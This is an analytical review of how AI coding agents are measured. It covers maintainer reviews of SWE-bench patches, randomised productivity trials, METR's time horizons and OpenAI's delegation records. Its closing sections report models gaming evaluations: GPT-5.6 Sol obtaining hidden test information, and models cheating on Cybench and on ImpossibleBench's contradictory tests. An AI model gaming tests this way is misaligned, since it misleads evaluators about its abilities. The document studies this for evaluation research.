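In August 2025 METR published a small study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged without changes. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but fixing them would still take an estimated 26 minutes each on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had needed for a typical task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

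Four patches is a small sample. Even if half of all patches that passed the tests were good enough, four chosen at random would all fall short about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't the people who decide what goes into these projects.

For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would on a real proposal, and METR didn't tell them where the patches came from. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

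Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and checked this with the 31 that had failed. Those 31 covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found only one task on which a valid patch had failed the tests.

This check matters because Aggarwal and Hu judged the tests too strict in 23% of the benchmark's tasks. One task in 27 is about 4%, but the true share could be as high as 19% because the sample is so small, and METR did not choose the patches at random. Correcting for the 4% hardly changed METR's results. If the tests had rejected many more good patches than that, the maintainers' acceptance rate would be higher than METR reports.

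### Human patches as a baseline

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human developers had written for the same tasks. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the four maintainers accepted only 68%. On average, they rated the patches as 90% of the way to an acceptable change, which suggests that many of the rejections were over details on which maintainers differ.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. This avoids blaming the models for rejections that human work would also have received. A raw rate of 34% becomes 34/68, or 50%, meaning that the maintainers accepted the model's patches half as often as the human ones. The test scores need no such adjustment because the human patches all pass the benchmark's tests.

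On average across the five models, the test score was 24 points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate and 35 points higher than the raw one. These two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The 68% baseline is based on 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since that code is already in their projects. If this made them more lenient, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide.

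The gap also differed between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their results can't separate the project's standards from the reviewer's own strictness. On all three projects, though, maintainers accepted clearly fewer patches than passed the tests.

METR also converted the results into time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. These figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

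### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests because they did not fix the reported fault, or fixed it and broke something else. These rejections fit the finding by Wang, Pradel and Liu that weak tests let wrong patches through. Maintainers rejected other patches that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. SWE-bench's tests were not designed to detect these problems, so improving the tests would not close this part of the gap.

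The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

METR also recounted the results, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to an acceptable change. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so maintainers' fussiness over small details does not explain the gap.

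The evidence is too weak to show whether newer models are closing or widening the gap between test scores and adjusted acceptance rates. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release. On scikit-learn, adjusted acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

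METR says it is not claiming a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer normally revises a patch after review. Better instructions might remove many of the complaints about style, much as Huang and Yang's loop of checking and revising improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one would be.

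### A randomised trial of working time

Acceptance rates for a model's patches do not show whether AI saves developers time. A developer might reject most of the patches and still save time by using the few good ones, or might accept many and spend the time saved on checking them.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, timed developers in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and METR paid them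 $150 an hour.

Earlier field studies had often counted lines of code or accepted changes. AI can raise such counts without any more work getting done, for instance if it writes longer code or if developers split one change into several. In this trial the developers defined each task before the coin toss, so the AI could not affect what counted as a task. The researchers estimated

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

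so that a negative *S* means AI saved time.

The trial estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group were by chance slightly harder, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this using the developers' own forecasts. For a task that takes two hours without AI, a 19% slowdown adds about 23 minutes, with an interval from about two to 47 minutes. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but the interval is too wide to give a good estimate of how much.

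Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and knew their projects very well, while the AI was unreliable, performed poorly in large codebases and did not have access to knowledge that nobody had written down. The slowdown was greater on tasks that the developers knew better. These conditions are unusual, and the researchers note that their results are compatible with large time savings for someone starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code.

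At the time, leading models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR later wrote that the gap between test results and maintainers' reviews makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, since a patch that passes the tests may still need a lot of work from a developer.

### What the developers believed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

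The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the effect of AI on those times. This may be because some found the work less tiring with AI, and easier work may seem quicker, though Becker and colleagues found mixed evidence for this.

Surveys of developers' own impressions are therefore weak evidence of time saved. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast and their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expects speed to overstate value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, although the project hardly needed one.

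Developers in the 2025 trial thought their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the threefold gain reported in 2026 was overestimated by the same factor, the real gain would still be about twofold. But nobody knows whether different people using newer tools make the same error.

### Refusing to work without AI

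METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, and a random draw again decided which tasks allowed AI. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Group | Change in working time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
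| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a time saving, but both intervals include zero. For the returning developers, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster is larger than chance alone would usually produce. Some of that change could come from who returned, since six of the original 16 developers did not.

METR considers the new estimates unreliable for a different reason. By then many developers used agents every day, and more of them declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people.

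A trial can understate the saving from AI if developers keep back tasks on which it helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and that AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps back three of the five tasks on which AI helps, the trial includes only seven tasks. AI cuts their total from 14 hours to 12, so the measured saving would be 14%. The coin toss cannot correct this, because it only makes the two groups alike among the tasks that developers submit.

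Another problem was that some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably saved these developers more time in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, and that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the saving.

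The trial now had the same problem as a benchmark with unrepresentative tasks, and progress in AI made it worse. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will work without it, so the trial loses the developers and tasks on which AI has the largest effect. Higher pay and shorter experiments might help. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part.

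### Giving people different models

Another solution is to let everyone use AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which each participant was randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to complete the same task, making a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster.

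Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't hold back tasks, so the design avoids the main problems of the second trial.

The pilot also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much either model helps compared with working unaided. Its single task has a clear numerical result, which makes it more like a benchmark than like maintaining a large project. More participants would make the estimate for this task more precise but would not show how the speed-up varies from task to task. The ratio of 1.8 applies to one level of performance and might be different for an easier or harder target. METR published the pilot as an unpolished research note, with less review than its full studies receive.

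### An accidental experiment

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared models in ordinary work. On 12 June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, so the same people were working on the same projects with a different model.

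Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and measured the share of their pull requests, or proposed changes to a project on GitHub, that projects merged into their code within seven days. A comparison group of 8,908 developers had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. If, for example, the merge rate fell by three points among Fable 5 users during the suspension and by two in the comparison group, Hua would attribute one point to losing Fable 5.

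Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied developers who switched to a newer Claude model at one of five other releases in 2026. Their merge rate fell by 0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Around these releases, they merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than developers who did not switch (−4.9% to +10.2%).

Like the benchmarks it was supposed to check, the merge rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so the rate could have risen by at most 7.3 points. Merging also meant something different here from acceptance in METR's study. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from anyone else.

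The weekly count has no such ceiling, but a one-line correction adds as much to it as a month's redesign. Developers with a better model might take on harder work, or do the same amount of work in fewer hours, and the count would not change. Use of Fable 5 was also uneven. It appeared in 82% of its users' pull requests in the three days before the suspension, but in only 27% after access returned. Hua therefore gives good evidence that the stronger model did not greatly change how often developers merged their work, but the paper's title claims more than that.

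This result is compatible with METR's pilot, in which Fable 5 saved a lot of time compared with an older model, Opus 4.6. METR measured the hours people needed to reach a fixed result, while Hua did not measure hours of work.

### Acceptance, time and the difference between models

| Design | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' review | Share of patches that maintainers would accept unchanged | The value of patches that need a little more work |
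| Trial with and without AI | Time to finish a task | People and tasks that depend on AI |
| Fixed task with two models | Time to reach the same result with each model | The benefit over using no AI, and other kinds of task |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | Share of pull requests merged within a week | Time spent, difficulty and quality |

No fixed formula converts one of these quantities into another. Suppose a task takes a developer 120 minutes alone, and maintainers would accept a third of an agent's patches. If prompting the agent and checking its patch take 30 minutes, and the developer starts from scratch whenever the patch is unacceptable, the average time is 30 + (2/3 × 120), or 110 minutes, a saving of 8%. If prompting and checking take 50 minutes, the average is 130 minutes, a loss of 8%. If they take 50 minutes but a rejected patch still saves half the work, the average is 50 + (2/3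 × 60), or 90 minutes, a saving of 25%.

In its August 2025 study, METR estimated that the 15 patches, including those that had failed the tests, would take an average of 42 minutes to fix, on tasks that took people about 78 minutes. By that estimate, even an agent whose patches were never acceptable could have saved time. But developers in the trial, which included the same two projects, were slower with AI overall. This may be partly because METR's researchers could see the finished human solution when they made their estimates, while a developer at work first has to find out what is wrong with the patch.

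## Long tasks: test results against records of real research work

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, expresses an AI agent's ability as a length of human working time. In November 2026 METR updated it with longer tasks, and OpenAI published figures on how often agents finished work that its researchers gave them. The writer Ramez Naam compared the two kinds of measurement and concluded that test-based horizons are dozens of times too long for real research work.

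### How METR calculates a time horizon

The calculation has three steps, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. An agent attempts each task six times. A program marks the results, and people check suspicious runs for cheating.
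3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

The curve is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *P* is the probability of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, because each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for its original tasks.

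Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon *h* of 16 hours and a slope β of 0.7, so that each doubling in task length roughly doubles the odds of failure. The odds of success are 1:1 on a 16-hour task, about 2:1 on an eight-hour task and about 4:1, or 80%, on a four-hour task. The 80% horizon is therefore only about four hours. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 2^(1.39/β), where 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, so the two horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter.

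A model can have very different success rates on tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

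### How reliable the human times are

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Most of the tasks longer than a minute came from the HCAST set, and METR used 286 successful attempts by people, about three per task, to estimate how long those tasks take. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that this sample is tiny and that METR recruited the people largely through its professional network. METR also paid them by the hour and offered a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so the others had little reason to hurry. About a third of HCAST's tasks had public solutions that models might have seen in training.

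The people METR timed were also new to the projects. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than them on problems from METR's code. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

An error that overstated the length of every task by the same factor would not change the growth rate. Witkin replies that the error may be larger for long tasks, where expertise probably saves the most time. Suppose a task that METR counts as one hour takes an expert an hour, but one that METR counts as 16 hours takes an expert only four. If an agent's measured horizon rose from one hour to 16, it would appear to have doubled four times, but in experts' hours it would have doubled only twice. The true doubling time would be twice as long as the measured one.

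In a post on the LessWrong forum, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The stable doubling time is good evidence that random timing errors do not explain the trend. It does not fully answer Witkin, because the data could not be used to test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and such a bias could change the doubling time.

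The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

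### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

As agents improved, METR ran out of tasks that were hard enough. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do.

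*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update of 20 November, adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the original paper. That is tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

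The agents did worse when the work required judgement. In one task, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. METR's own thread about the update described them as "borderline-useful". Both accounts could be true if the best designs were nearly useful, and in both the agents were much weaker at this task than at programming. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

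METR had seen something similar in June. Claude Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the result. Programs can check much of programming and mathematics, but finding out whether a new research direction is a good one may take months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing software projects that would take people months or years, when the results were easy to check. An agent can therefore have a horizon of months on one kind of work and of hours or less on another. METR expects horizons to range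 over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### OpenAI's records of delegated work

A company that uses agents every day has another source of evidence in its records of what people asked the agents to do and what happened. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an analysis of such records from the company's research organisation. An AI agent, used as a classifier, reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would need.

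Excluding the tasks with uncertain outcomes could change the success rate. If they made up a fifth of all tasks, a 46% success rate among the others could mean an overall rate anywhere from 37% to 57%.

In November OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated tasks of two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

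The last two columns of the table give rough estimates of the horizons these rates imply. The estimates come from drawing METR's curve through the two success rates for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two groups.

| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
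| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because the October curve is flatter. But the 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than the two-hour tasks it is based on. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely change.

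The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks of two to four hours and 10% of unusual ones. If the routine share rose from 26% to 72%, the overall rate would rise from 23% to 46% even if the agents had not improved. But that would be a very large change in the mix of tasks in seven months, so better agents probably explain much of the gain.

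Success also varied greatly between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A single success rate for "research" therefore depends on how much of each kind of work researchers hand over. OpenAI's interviewees also criticised the agents' research judgement, which fits the weak results on METR's open-ended tasks. The two findings support each other because they come from different kinds of evidence, people's experience at work and scored tests.

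### Naam's comparison

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from METR's tests with horizons derived from company records, both at 80% success. It uses OpenAI's November figures and similar ones from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

| Source of the longer horizon | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
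| Tests, for the same models as in the records | 33 | 41 |
| Tests, for the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasts very fast progress | 111 | 114 |

The test-based horizon for the best models is 26.7 hours. Dividing it by the ratios gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by the two success rates.

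Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them, while real work is messy even in computer science. He credits METR with recognising this and working to improve its tests. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than in the forecasts.

METR's original data offer some support for the first point. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for 16 kinds of messiness that distinguish hard real tasks from test tasks. According to Witkin, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now old, but the result shows that messiness lowered scores within METR's own test.

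### Replies to Naam

The post lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the test-based horizons rely on the wrong measure. Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks, into the horizons that METR would be expected to find, instead of using runs of these models on METR's tasks. The figure of 26.7 hours is therefore an extrapolation, well above the 16 hours at which METR had called its own measurements unreliable.

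Another objection is that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of OpenAI's. The ratio of 133 compares the best models from any company with the agents that OpenAI's researchers used, so some of it may reflect a difference between models. Comparing the same models lowers the ratio to 33, which is the better figure to discuss.

The third objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to reproduce a result that was a mistake. METR's tasks rarely have this problem, because a person has usually completed them.

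Even a modest share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible, the agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four would have to succeed on 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. Its 80% horizon would fall from four hours to about one, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 16 hours to about 11. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

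Naam's choice of the 80% level therefore makes the gap look larger. Moving from 80% to 50% success multiplies a test horizon by about four, if the slope is 0.7, but it multiplies OpenAI's internal horizon by about 11, from 12 minutes to 2.2 hours. At 50%, the ratio of 33 would shrink to about 12. Still, one argument for using 80% is that few people want to delegate work that fails half the time.

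### Differences in what the two sources count

| | METR's tests | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | METR picks self-contained tasks with clear goals | Researchers delegate whatever they choose |
| Human time | Mostly that of skilled newcomers, though METR estimates many of the longest tasks | An estimate for each task |
| Success | A program marks the result | An AI classifier judges the session |
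| Missing information | The instructions should contain everything needed | The researcher may have to supply it |

The difference in how human time is measured may matter most. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the project, the same task could count as two hours in the records and ten or more in METR's test. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors. A factor of 5 would reduce the ratio of 12 to about 2.4, and a factor of 18 would reduce it to less than 1. The adjustment is uncertain because the comparison covered only a few problems from METR's own code, and OpenAI describes its measure only as the time a human would take.

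The definition of success probably makes the internal horizons shorter too. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. If a researcher answers one question about an unclear request, the task does not count as an unaided success, although the agent may have done nearly all the work. In METR's tests nobody needs to answer such questions, because the instructions are supposed to be complete. A classifier can also make mistakes in either direction, such as accepting code that a colleague later finds to be wrong.

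The effect of researchers' choices about what to delegate is harder to predict. They may keep tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would raise the success rate in the records and hide part of the gap. Or they may hand over difficult tasks because trying takes little effort, which would lower the success rate. As agents improve, people delegate harder work, so the success rate can stay flat while the agents get better. That could explain some of the slow growth Naam found between June and October.

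### Which comparisons are sound

Comparisons within METR's tests are the most reliable. Every agent faces the same kind of task under the same rules, and the reanalysis found that the growth rate holds despite most doubts about the human times. These comparisons support the claim that agents are improving very quickly at self-contained technical tasks. OpenAI's two months are also reasonably comparable, except that the mix of tasks changed.

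The three-minute difference between OpenAI and Google means little. Their researchers delegate different work, and both figures fall between two and 30 minutes, a range where Fithian found that the time a task takes a human is a poor measure of its difficulty, at least on METR's tasks.

The records are credible evidence that agents do worse on real research work than on the tests, but the ratio of 33 is not a credible measure of how much worse. It combines real weaknesses of the agents with the effects of impossible tasks, different human times and a stricter rule about help, and the published figures do not show how much each contributes. Naam is still right that a 16-hour horizon does not justify handing an agent two days of an experienced colleague's work, and METR gives the same warning about its own figures.

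OpenAI could separate these causes by studying a random sample of its delegated tasks. People would first check which tasks were possible and whether the agent had succeeded. Newcomers and team members would then be timed doing the same tasks. Fitting METR's curve to the results would give two time horizons, one based on newcomers' times, which could be compared with the tests, and one based on the times of the people who delegate the work.

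## GPT-5.6 Sol: how cheating changes a score

In June 2026, METR's estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released, varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on which runs METR counted as successes. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same harness.

METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In some runs GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of working out a solution. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same set of runs:

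| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The top of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

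### The three rules applied to ten runs

Suppose an agent attempts six two-hour tasks and four 16-hour tasks, once each. It solves five of the two-hour tasks honestly and fails the sixth. It fails one of the 16-hour tasks and cheats on the other three, and each cheat passes the tests.

| Treatment of cheating | Two-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 50% |
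| Drop the runs | 5 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 71% |
| Count as success | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 80% |

Counting the cheats as failures assumes that the agent could not have done any of those three tasks honestly, but it may have cheated on tasks it could have solved. If it could have solved one of the three, its honest success rate would be 60%, and none of the rules gives that figure.

Dropping the cheating runs leaves a single long run, so the result for long tasks would have been 100% instead of 0% if that run had gone the other way. Dropping runs also assumes that the agent would have done as well on the dropped tasks as on the rest. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, this removes likely failures and raises the estimate. In METR's evaluation, dropping the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in the set were meant to take a person 16 hours or more,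 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

Counting the cheats as successes measures how often the agent passes the tests by any means. In the example, its success rate falls only from 83% to 75% as the tasks get longer. Drawing METR's curve through those two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 1,400 hours, although no task was longer than 16 hours.

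The choice of rule matters less for an ordinary success rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises from a benchmark called Cybench. With neutral instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. They cheated or tried to in 33.0% of runs, and dropping those runs would give a success rate of 39%. The highest of these three success rates is 1.6 times the lowest, compared with 24 times for METR's horizons. A time horizon is much more sensitive because a moderate change in success on the longest tasks can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%.

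METR's standard rule works well for someone deciding whether to give the model work, since a model that cheats on a task usually produces nothing useful. The rule is less suitable for a safety assessment, because it can hide an ability that the model has but did not use.

### Reaching a judgement without a usable number

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

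The trend is fairly strong evidence against the highest estimate, 270 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR had tested earlier, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 270 takes about four doublings, or roughly 15 months of progress even at the fast rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 16 hours to 40, the top of the interval under METR's standard rule, would take less than five months. The trend is therefore weak evidence about where GPT-5.6 Sol falls between 11 and 40 hours. It also can't be used to detect a model that breaks the trend, which is what a safety evaluation most needs to catch.

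The other benchmark scores are more direct evidence because they measure the model itself, but they were supplied by its developer, and cheating may have raised them too. If even inflated scores were unremarkable, a large hidden leap in capability is less likely, unless the benchmarks were already saturated. METR had reasonable grounds for ruling out fully automated research, but it could not use the same evidence to replace the missing time horizon.

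METR disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR understood this review to cover only confidential information, and reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

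### Tasks with no honest solution

It is often hard to tell cheating from an unusual solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that nobody can pass honestly. The researchers took coding tasks from existing benchmarks and used a language model to change the tests so that they contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to return false for 7. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions when a test conflicted with them, so any pass counts as cheating.

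The researchers kept a task from SWE-bench Verified only if both the original developer's fix and an empty patch failed the altered tests. That left 349 tasks, each in two versions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one wrong expected value.

These rates do not show how much of an ordinary score comes from cheating, because a model can also pass an ordinary task by doing the work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its records of GPT-5 on 498 unaltered SWE-bench Verified tasks and found no case in which the model had passed by looking up a later version of the code or by writing code that merely satisfied the tests. The search may have missed some cases, and cheating was easier in Zhong and colleagues'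 tests because agents could see and edit the tests they had to pass. Still, a model may rarely cheat on ordinary tasks even if it often cheats on tasks that cannot be passed honestly.

They found that models cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easier. This matters for METR's standard rule because it makes cheating weak evidence that a task was beyond the model's ability. However, no model could have passed any of the tests in this experiment honestly.

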